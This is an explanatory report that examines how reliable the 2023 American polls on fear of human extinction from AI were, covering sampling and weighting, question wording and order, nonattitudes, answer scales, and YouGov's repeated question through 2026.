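# How reliable were the 2023 polls on public fear of extinction from AI?

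## The 2023 polls and what a survey answer can show

In 2023 American pollsters began asking the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out the human race, and whether the companies building it should slow down. Four of the results were widely repeated. In April the polling company YouGov (2023) found that 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 69% of the same respondents said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In August the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank, announced itself with the press release *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which reported that 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily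 life* (2023) found that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI.

The numbers soon spread beyond the pollsters' own pages. *New survey*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on risks from AI, repeated the 46% and the 69%. The magazine Reason reported that almost 70% endorsed a pause. The Hill, which has a political readership in Washington, cited the 76% in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

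Recent events gave pollsters reason to ask about extinction in 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed this pause letter, which later gathered more than 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Within days the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) was asking Americans whether they agreed with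 it.

There are many polls on AI besides the ones that produced the four famous figures. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes 45 surveys. The table shows the 2023 surveys most relevant to fear of extinction and support for slowing AI down, along with Pew's. The details of the Public First, Reuters/Ipsos and June YouGov polls come from AI Impacts, which gives one date for each.

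| Pollster | Field dates, 2023 | Sample size | Type of sample | Subject asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | to 19 March | 2,052 | Online | Pace of AI development; chance of extinction |
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults | Opt-in panel | AI overtaking human intelligence; a pause; concern about extinction |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | Nine possible causes of extinction; a pause, in three wordings |
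| Rethink Priorities | 14 or 21 April (its report gives both) | 2,444 adults | Opt-in pool | A pause; regulation; daily worry; likelihood of extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos | to 15 May | 4,415 adults | Online | Whether AI puts humankind's future at risk |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | Opt-in pool | The CAIS statement; daily worry; probability of extinction |
| YouGov | to 5 June | 2,000 | Opt-in panel | The CAIS statement; a pause |
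| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | Online, fielded by YouGov | Threat to human existence; slowing down; regulation |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 adults | Probability panel | Concern and excitement about AI in daily life |

### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

Most of these polls drew on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. YouGov rewards its panel members with points. Such a pool does not mirror the country, so the pollster has to correct for the differences. For its second April poll, YouGov drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to represent the population, then picked panel members to match them. It then weighted the responses by gender, age, race, education, turnout and vote in 2020, party identification and voter registration. Under weighting, if people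 under 30 make up 10% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each of their answers counts double.

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in research, and used a more elaborate correction called multilevel regression and poststratification. Its analysts estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then weighted the estimate for each combination of these traits by that combination's share of the population.

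Weighting corrects only the differences that a pollster has measured. If, among 40-year-old women with degrees who vote Democratic, those who join survey websites are more enthusiastic about technology than those who don't, the weighted sample will contain the right number of such women and still give the wrong answer. Rethink Priorities' June invitation mentioned only "A survey about current attitudes", so that people with strong feelings about AI would not select themselves. In both polls, its analysts also checked the results against internet use. In April, infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, so an overly online sample would if anything understate concern. But Rethink Priorities conceded that no method corrects every such bias.

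Pew uses a probability panel, recruited by random sampling of residential addresses, so nearly every US adult could be invited. It also weights the answers. People can still refuse, but they are not selected for their interest in surveys. Pew has the strongest sample in the table, but its headline question was about daily life, not extinction. The word "representative" is looser, and is weak evidence of a good sample. In *Surveys Considered Harmful*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently.

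A poll's margin of error measures only chance error. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them give some answer, then in about 95 of 100 such draws the sample's share will lie within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the population's. For 1,001 people and an even split, this is 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reported 3.3, presumably because weighting makes a sample behave like a somewhat smaller one. For YouGov's 20,810 respondents, the formula gives 0.7 points. Subgroups have larger margins. In KFF's *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2013), a survey by an American health-policy organisation, the margin was 3 points for all 1,206 respondents and 9 points for the 154 who were under 65 and uninsured.

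For an opt-in panel, even this rests on the assumption that matching and weighting make up for the lack of random selection. The formula also has no term for a question's wording, its place in the questionnaire or the answers on offer, which can matter far more than chance. In AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is 1% in one survey and 15% in another. The group attributed the gap to framing, and sampling error in polls of two thousand people is far too small to explain it.

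### Possibility, probability, worry and priority

Even with a perfect sample, the answers would need interpreting, because a question about AI and extinction may capture a belief that extinction is possible, an estimate of how probable it is, a feeling of worry, or a wish for the government to deal with it ahead of other problems. A respondent can easily have some of these without the others. Someone may accept that AI could end humanity, put the chance at one in a thousand, rarely think about it, and vote on the price of groceries. Someone else may lie awake worrying about losing his job to a machine and regard talk of extinction as nonsense.

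YouGov's 46% depends on the word "concerned", which is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have taken it to refer to how probable the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. If they took it to refer to how bad extinction would be, even a person who thought it very unlikely could truthfully say she was somewhat concerned, since the end of the human race is about as bad as an outcome can get. When Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and worry separately, an estimated 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

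The AI Policy Institute's phrase "could eventually pose a threat" describes little more than a possibility, so agreeing with it shows only weak concern. Naming AI as the most important political issue shows much stronger concern, and AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of people did so.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between what people think, what they feel and how they act, and warn that one does not translate directly into another. They used a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, in which the vast majority of the public-opinion questions concern what people think. There is less evidence on how people feel and on how they act, though a campaigner or a senator would most want to know how they act.

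### Answers from people who had no view

A more troubling possibility is that the respondent had no view until asked. Political scientists call an answer made up on the spot a nonattitude, or a pseudo-opinion. The idea goes back to a 1964 essay by the American political scientist Philip Converse, who used interviews with the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping coins.

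*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, explains why Converse did not think many of them had changed their minds. The national totals barely moved, so converts in one direction would have had to cancel out converts in the other almost exactly. Answers from 1956 also predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did, whereas gradual changes of mind should have weakened the link over the longer gap. Converse proposed instead that some people held firm views and gave the same answer each time, while the rest answered as if at random. If six people in twenty have firm views on an evenly divided question and the other fourteen flip coins, on average seven of the fourteen will repeat their earlier answer by luck, so thirteen in twenty will give the same answer both times. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing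 to private business.

This matters for the 2023 polls because a percentage can hold steady from poll to poll while many respondents answer at random. A second survey with the same result is therefore good evidence about the question and the sample, but weak evidence that respondents hold a lasting opinion. To find out whether they do, a pollster has to ask the same people again.

Christopher Achen and other critics of Converse argued that voters had steady views and that vague questions measured them badly. Converse could reply that people who had shown a special interest in an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so the questions were not useless. Smith took a middle position, describing a continuum from no view at all, through weak and changeable views, to settled conviction.

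A cleaner test is to ask about something that does not exist. In research published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked a sample from the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% offered opinions. In both sets of experiments, the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first explicitly offered respondents the chance to say they had no opinion.

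Most people who took sides had some basis for their answer. One of Schuman and Presser's bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many respondents seem to have inferred from its name that it would curb inflation and supported it for that reason. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a later British study, likewise concludes that respondents work out what a question probably means and answer it through their party loyalties and the political talk of the day, rather than by a "mental coin flip". This is a milder diagnosis than Converse's. An improvised answer about AI may still carry information about the person who gives it, such as a distrust of technology companies or a general unease about change, but it isn't a considered opinion on whether AI will kill everyone.

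When a subject is new and technical, people may make up their survey answers on the spot. Converse found answers least stable on matters remote from ordinary experience, and extinction by a future machine is very remote. Few respondents had much information to draw on. In Pew's summer survey, only 33% of adults had heard a lot about AI, and 35% were not sure whether it helped or hurt people looking for products online. In YouGov's April survey, only 13% were not sure how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It is odd that more people had an answer about extinction than about online shopping, though the comparison is rough, because the surveys used different panels and formats and people can fear something without understanding it.

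Rethink Priorities saw the problem in its own poll. It called the topic "complicated and likely novel to most respondents" and began a separate qualitative study to find out whether its questions were eliciting real attitudes. People with no existing view have to build an answer from whatever is at hand, which may include the question's description of AI or the question before it. Monmouth University's pollsters described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", a phrase that Rethink Priorities suspected brought hostile machines to mind. On 3 April, YouGov asked respondents about extinction straight after a question that quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity".

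## YouGov's finding that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter appeared, YouGov put three questions about AI to 20,810 US adults. It asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then quoted the letter and asked about a pause, and finally asked about extinction. The results page for the extinction question, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), is titled with the question's opening words, and the question ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In response, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure. The 46% figure combines the first two groups, and nearly three in five of those people were somewhat rather than very concerned.

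The design had two weaknesses. Respondents had just read the letter's warning, which could have influenced their next answer. The question also assumed that AI could end the human race, which left people who found the idea absurd with no better answer than "not at all concerned". After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov wrote a new questionnaire to address both problems and ran it from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens.

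### The redesigned poll

In the new questionnaire, YouGov first asked how likely the human race was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about its ending, whatever the cause. These questions didn't mention AI. YouGov then named nine possible causes: AI, nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change, an act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. It had compiled the list partly from an earlier poll in which people said in their own words what might cause extinction.

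YouGov first asked respondents how likely AI was to end humanity, and it didn't ask those who answered "impossible" how concerned they were. It had dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction questions, so the letter could no longer influence those answers.

The result hardly changed. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. Another 10% said that extinction from AI was impossible and were not asked how concerned they were, so just over half of those who were asked said they were concerned. Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

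This answers the simplest objection, that the pause letter had frightened people into saying they were concerned. If the letter had added ten points to the original figure, the new poll should have come out near 36%. The new poll's margin of error was about 3 points, so an effect of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. A large effect would have shown up unless something else in the new questionnaire cancelled it out.

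YouGov made several changes at once, and they may not all have affected concern in the same direction. Removing the letter and adding the filter should have lowered it. But respondents were now asked about AI after considering the end of humanity over four time periods, which is at least as gloomy an introduction as a sentence from an open letter. To separate these effects, YouGov would have needed to give half the respondents each question order. It ran a split-ballot experiment in this poll, but on the wording of the pause question.

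The filter removed respondents who said extinction from AI was impossible, which answers the objection that the question presupposed its own premise. Nine in ten respondents didn't rule extinction out, though that is a very weak commitment. The filter did much less about nonattitudes, because it removed people who had a view, while those who had never thought about the matter went on to say how concerned they were. They could choose "not sure", but listing that as the last option encourages people to admit they have no opinion less than asking them outright would.

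Both polls also drew on the same opt-in panel, so the redesign did not change the source of the sample. Results from the second poll suggest this could matter. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. YouGov did not weight by AI use. If its panel had ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few people who never used AI, the national figure would be about 2.6 points too high. However, Rethink Priorities found in the same month that infrequent internet users were more concerned about AI, which would push the error the other way. Neither pattern is strong enough to reduce 46% to a small share.

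### More concern about nuclear extinction than about extinction

YouGov itself pointed out a more serious problem with the redesigned poll. When the poll asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. But later in the same questionnaire, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it, and the same share were concerned that a world war would.

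These answers are inconsistent. If nuclear weapons kill everyone, the human race has ended, so a person who is concerned about the first has a reason to be concerned about the second. The general figure should therefore be at least as high as the figure for any one cause, but it was 23 points lower than the figure for nuclear weapons. At least 23% of respondents must have expressed concern about nuclear extinction but not about extinction in general. Only 17% had this level of concern about none of the nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. Since 43% were concerned about extinction in general, at least 40% of the sample gave inconsistent answers.

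YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a more general one that includes it. For example, a burglary by a former tenant with a spare key can seem more likely than a burglary by anyone, because it is easier to picture. The explanation does not fit perfectly, because the fallacy is about probability and the poll asked about concern. Someone can consistently be calm about humanity dying out at some point in the next million years and frightened of a nuclear war next spring. Respondents may also have been unprepared for the general question and grown more concerned as they went through the list. YouGov could have checked this by asking the general question again at the end.

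Another explanation is that respondents answered an easier question than the one on the screen. Someone who reads "nuclear weapons" and "end of the human race" may just report how they feel about nuclear weapons. The age breakdown gives this some support. Concern about extinction in general fell from 62% among adults under 30 to 29% among those aged 65 and over, but concern about nuclear weapons ending humanity did not vary with age. The gap between the two was therefore more than 30 points among older people and small among the young. Older Americans lived through the Cold War and plausibly had a settled feeling about nuclear weapons, which they reported whether or not the question mentioned extinction.

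In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 had at least some concern about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Each figure was within two points of that age group's concern about human extinction in general. The AI question may therefore have partly measured a general pessimism about the human future, which was more common among the young.

Whichever explanation is right, a question that names a cause will produce more concern than one that doesn't. If YouGov had divided AI into several more vivid threats, such as an AI that designs a virus and an AI that takes control of missiles, it would probably have found substantial concern about each, and more than 46% might well have been concerned about at least one. The 46% cannot all have already feared extinction from AI, because a smaller share said they were concerned about extinction of any kind before YouGov suggested any causes.

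### AI compared with other threats

A ranking partly avoids this problem, because naming a cause should inflate the answers for every cause on the list. In the redesigned poll, AI ranked fifth of nine causes by concern. It ranked lower, ahead of only infertility and alien invasion, by the share of people who thought each cause at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

In August 2025 YouGov (2025) instead gave 1,128 citizens a list of eleven causes and asked them to choose up to three that were most likely to bring about human extinction. "Robots / artificial intelligence" again came fifth, but only 16% chose it. The table compares the two polls, matching causes that YouGov worded slightly differently in each.

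| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chosen among the three most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| World war | 66% | not listed |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | not listed |
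| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row is the most useful one for judging the 46%. A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens ending the human race, but when people had to choose, only 2% chose aliens. Respondents can easily express concern about every item on a list, so even the lowest figures on this scale are high. AI scored 21 points higher than aliens in 2023, so its figure reflects more than this tendency, but 46% on this scale indicates much less concern than it seems to on its own.

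AI placed lower in other pollsters' rankings. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI. In Public First's survey the month before, AI came sixth of seven dangers by how much people worried about it. A single choice understates concern, since a person who puts nuclear war first and AI a close second counts only towards nuclear war. Polls of American opinion about AI and extinction produced figures of 4% with one choice, 16% with three and 46% with no limit. The question format explains much of the difference, though the polls also differed in date and sample.

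### Probability or severity

Soon after the first poll, David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that asking "how concerned" people are mixes the probability of extinction with its severity. He added that people seldom take survey questions literally and instead consider what the pollster seems to want to know and what they themselves want to convey. Someone who wants to signal that extinction would be a catastrophe may therefore answer "very concerned". He predicted that this would slightly raise reported concern.

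The redesigned poll did not fix this problem, because it kept the word "concerned", but it also asked about likelihood. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers look forward to the end or regard it as out of human hands. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. So, as Moss suspected, concern does not simply reflect how likely people think an outcome is.

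But the act of God also counts against the strong version of his objection. If people had been rating only how bad extinction would be, all nine causes should have scored about the same, since the outcome is the same in each case. Instead, concern ranged from 25% for aliens to 66% for nuclear weapons. Most respondents must have considered plausibility to some extent, and Moss's word "slightly" seems about right for the size of the effect.

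### The same question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November 2023, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. About a year later the figure had fallen to 36%, according to Nanji, who reported the poll for the marketing site MarketingProfs. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). In spring 2026 it was 45%, in a poll that changed the question only by replacing "AI" with "artificial intelligence (AI)" (YouGov, 2026).

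| Field dates | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 45% |

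Some of this movement is real. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is 3.8 × √2, or 5.4 points. The fall from 43% to 36% clearly exceeds that margin, while the rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 barely exceeds it. The one-point gap between April 2023 and April 2026 is well within the margin.

Differences in the questionnaires could account for part of the rest. In 2026, respondents were asked the extinction question after rating ten harms from a list of fifteen that included deepfakes and dangerous weapons, and immediately after choosing whether to trust generals or AI with deadly force. This order was far more leading than the one critics complained about in 2023. If it raised the figure, the recovery was smaller than it appears.

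If people were answering at random, the total would have stayed where it was. The ten-point swing therefore means that many people's answers were responding to something, though not necessarily to news about extinction. The rise from March to June 2025 came as Americans soured on AI in general. Over the same months, the share expecting AI's effects on society to be negative went from 40% to 47%, and the shares "very concerned" about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the loss of face-to-face contact each rose by five points. People who have come to dislike AI for what it does to schoolwork and the news may well express some of that dislike when a pollster asks about the end of the human race.

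Between December 2024 and March 2025, the negative share had already risen by six points, while concern about extinction rose by about one, so general mood is at most part of the explanation.

In the 2026 poll, 45% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about extinction. At least 65% were concerned about each of the fifteen other harms, and as many as 81% about deepfakes and the erosion of privacy. The share who were not sure how concerned they were about extinction rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in 2026.

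In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens whether "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and about 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI in particular, although the broader question should have drawn the higher figure because AI is a technology. The samples differed and the gap is small enough to be chance, but it runs in the same illogical direction as the nuclear result in 2023.

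Much of the concern behind the 46% seems to have been loosely held. It fell during 2024, when AI systems were improving quickly and people with a settled conviction that AI might kill everyone had little reason to drop it. Some people may have relaxed after living with ChatGPT for a year and a half without disaster, but a firmly held fear would not fade for that reason and then return within months as the public mood darkened. The net change also understates how many individuals changed their answers. The share who were very concerned was the most stable, at between 16% and 19% in every poll with a published breakdown. If there was a core of durable worry in 2023, it was probably nearer to that size than to 46%, though even this core could be made up of different people each time.

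The newest figures, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (published by mid-September 2026), show that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and everyone else answered as in 2023, the increase among liberals alone would raise the national figure by nearly five points.

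This gap may be recent, since a ranking taken a year earlier did not show it. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 18% of Republicans. However, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so the ranking may have missed concern about AI that a direct question would have found.

When opinion moves this far on one side of politics and hardly at all on the other, people are probably taking some of their cues from their own political camp. That can make a view last longer, because friends, politicians and news sources keep repeating it, but the shift can also be a passing reaction to events. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for NPR on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. If YouGov was polling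 during that week, the 61% has the same weakness as the April 2023 figure, which YouGov collected while the pause letter was still in the news.

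## How likely people said extinction was

Asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction should separate people who think it probable from people who only think it would be terrible. In YouGov's second April poll, which set no time limit, 44% of respondents called extinction very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a Rethink Priorities survey conducted days later, estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the mean answer was 26% and the median 15%. When the research company Public First (2023) gave Americans six options to choose from in March, the median answer was 1%.

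| Poll | Time limit | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 8–19 March 2023 | 100 years | Six options, from 1 in 10,000 to over 1 in 2 | Median of 1 in 100 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | None | Words | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 10 years | Words | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 50 years | Words | 22% at least moderately likely |
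| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | By 2100 | A percentage | Median 15%, mean 26% |

One could argue from these results that Americans think extinction from AI is very unlikely, or that they think it has about a one in six chance of happening.

### Time limits

A time limit ought to matter, because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year, it would be about 1% over ten years, 5% over fifty and 63% over a thousand. Someone who believed this could call extinction likely when asked without a time limit and very unlikely when asked about the next decade. Elsey and Moss suspected that some of YouGov's respondents were thinking of the very distant future.

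The two polls also labelled their answers differently. YouGov counted "somewhat likely" towards its 44%, while on Rethink Priorities' scale the option below "moderately likely" was "only slightly likely". A person who thought the chance was about 5% might have chosen "somewhat" in one poll and "only slightly" in the other. So both the time limit and the labels changed between the 44% and the 22%. The rise from 9% to 22% is easier to interpret, since the same people answered both questions on the same scale. But they could see that only the number of years had changed, which may have prompted them to raise their answers. Asking each half of the sample about only one time limit would have avoided this.

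YouGov's questions about extinction from any cause suggest that people hardly consider time unless a question mentions it. In that poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. Later in the questionnaire, with no time limit, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end it. At least 19% of respondents therefore called extinction by nuclear weapons likely without saying the same of extinction by any means in the next thousand years. Given a vivid cause and no date, they more plausibly took "likely" to mean something like "conceivable" than expected a nuclear war more than a thousand years from now. The 44% for AI also came from a question that named a cause and set no time limit.

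### How Rethink Priorities made its estimates

The April poll took place on 14 April. The version of Rethink Priorities' report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives that date at the start but 21 April in its methods section. The formal report, dated 22 May, gives 14 April throughout, including in its disclosures about data collection.

Respondents earned £0.75 for a survey of about five minutes and had to pass two attention checks, one near the start and one near the end. In April, 2,444 of 2,523 people finished, passed both checks and met the other conditions, and in June, 2,407 of 2,503 did. The checks catch people who click at random, but not attentive people who have never thought about extinction and make up an answer.

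Rethink Priorities set no quotas to make its Prolific sample resemble the country, so its estimates depend heavily on multilevel regression and poststratification. "Multilevel" means that the estimate for a small group draws on answers from larger, similar groups. If only two older Hispanic men from Wyoming took part, the estimate for such men would rest mostly on the answers of older people, Hispanic men and people from that region.

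The analysts weighted the responses using each group's share of the population from the 2020 American Community Survey, and estimated party affiliation from a large election study run from Harvard. If 40% of people under 45 and 10% of older people thought extinction likely, and under-45s made up 70% of the sample but only 45% of the population, the raw result would be 31% and the weighted result 23.5%.

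The correction can fix an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't show whether a person who typed "15%" meant it. Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that people who give probabilities may not understand what the different numbers imply.

### The mean of 26%

The 26% from June is the easiest of Rethink Priorities' estimates to misread because the answers were skewed, with most people giving low numbers and a minority giving very high ones. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

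A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median, which is the middle answer. If nine people answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 15, 20, 40, 60 and 92%, the mean would be 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer 1%, the same as Rethink Priorities' figures. Six of the nine answers would be below the mean. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 92%, the mean would drop to 18% and the median would stay at 15%.

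A headline that used the mean and said Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would describe almost nobody. The median is better, but it still doesn't show the difference between the people near zero and the people above 50%. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution and warned that a mean and standard deviation were very unlikely to describe answers like these well. Some of the high answers may also not be estimates, since people sometimes say "50%" when they mean they have no idea.

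According to the June report, 66% of people had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in April, presumably within ten years. Far fewer answered zero in June. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference. It also asked for a percentage, which separated people who thought extinction impossible from people who put the chance at 1%, though both could have called it "not at all likely".

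### What the answer options suggest

The different time periods in the questions cannot explain why Public First found a median estimate of 1% and Rethink Priorities found 15%. Public First asked about the next hundred years and Rethink Priorities about the 77 years to 2100, so Public First's median should have been higher. Public First finished polling in March, three days before the pause letter appeared, and news coverage may have raised people's estimates by June, when Rethink Priorities ran its poll, but it is very unlikely to have raised them fifteenfold.

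The answer options are a better explanation. Respondents assume that a pollster has chosen options to cover the normal range of opinion, so someone who is unsure looks for an answer that seems moderate. Three of Public First's six options were 1% or lower, which put 1% near the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 100, 1% is next to the bottom, and someone who thinks the risk is small but real may well write 5 or 10. People answering in whole percentages also cannot express a risk between 0 and 1%, whereas Public First's lowest option was 0.01%.

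| Public First's options | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

A small change in the answers would have moved Public First's median a long way, because the options were far apart. Excluding those who said they didn't know, about 48% of people chose 1 in 1,000 or less. If between one and two more people in every hundred respondents had done so, the median would have been 1 in 1,000 instead of the published 1 in 100. The list also had no option for zero, so people who thought extinction was impossible had to choose 1 in 10,000 or say they didn't know. The published table labels the second option "1 in 1,000 (0%)", presumably because of a rounding error. If respondents saw that label, it may have confused some of them.

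Public First also misreported the top of its scale. It gave the share who saw at least a 10% chance as "just over a quarter (19%)" in its summary, and as 26% of those with an opinion in the main text. The table shows that 26% is the share of all respondents, and that the share among people who gave an estimate was about 36%. The 19% matches the total if one of the two highest options is left out.

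The most dramatic evidence on answer formats comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced the results of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

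The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples. One example was a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, so anyone who wanted to say "less likely than anything on this list" had to write a bigger number than 10 million. College graduates also differ from the public as a whole. Even so, the answers would probably not have moved this far if people held a numerical opinion. More plausibly, they had a vague sense that extinction was unlikely and translated it into whatever scale they were given. If so, Public First's 1% and Rethink Priorities' 15% may express much the same feeling.

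Differences between groups were more consistent across question formats than the overall estimates were. In Public First's poll, 38% of people aged 25 to 34 put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 or more, against 17% of those 65 and over. Elsey and Moss, who used words instead of odds, also found that older people thought extinction less likely, and YouGov found that older people were less concerned about it.

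### Guessing what other people think

People might also misstate their views to avoid embarrassment, either hiding a fear of extinction so as not to seem unhinged or claiming one so as not to seem naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, because people who won't admit to an embarrassing opinion may still report honestly how common they think it is.

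The mean guess of how many people held this view was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held it themselves. This may mean that people slightly understated their own fear, but the guesses were imprecise. Respondents chose from ranges, which the analysts converted into percentages by fitting a curve, and the most popular range was 0–10%, which contains the 9%. Careless guesses also push the average up, because if the true figure is 9%, a guess can be at most nine points too low but up to 91 points too high. Elsey and Moss listed other explanations too, including the unfamiliarity of the task, and concluded that their data could not separate them.

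The test is still mildly useful for judging the 2023 polls. If many people had been exaggerating to seem well informed, their guesses about others' beliefs would probably have been lower than their own reported beliefs, but they were higher. The test doesn't rule out the problems of scale, because a sincere respondent can still have no number in mind.

### Whether true attitudes must lie well below 15%

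Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the list of polls for AI Impacts, argued in September 2023 that true attitudes, insofar as they exist, "must be much lower than 15%" because people see several other risks as bigger. In YouGov's ranking by concern, four causes came ahead of AI. If people gave AI a 15% chance of causing extinction and each of those four a higher chance, the total would be over 75%. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of its different causes cannot add up to more than 100%, but a total over 75% is still possible. His conclusion therefore follows only if people think extinction from all causes is much less likely than 75%.

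Only about half of YouGov's respondents said the end of humanity was even somewhat likely within a thousand years. Graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median 5% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. If four other causes were each more likely than AI, that would leave at most 1% for AI, yet the same graduates gave AI 2%. Medians need not add up, but people do not appear to be dividing a fixed total among the possible causes.

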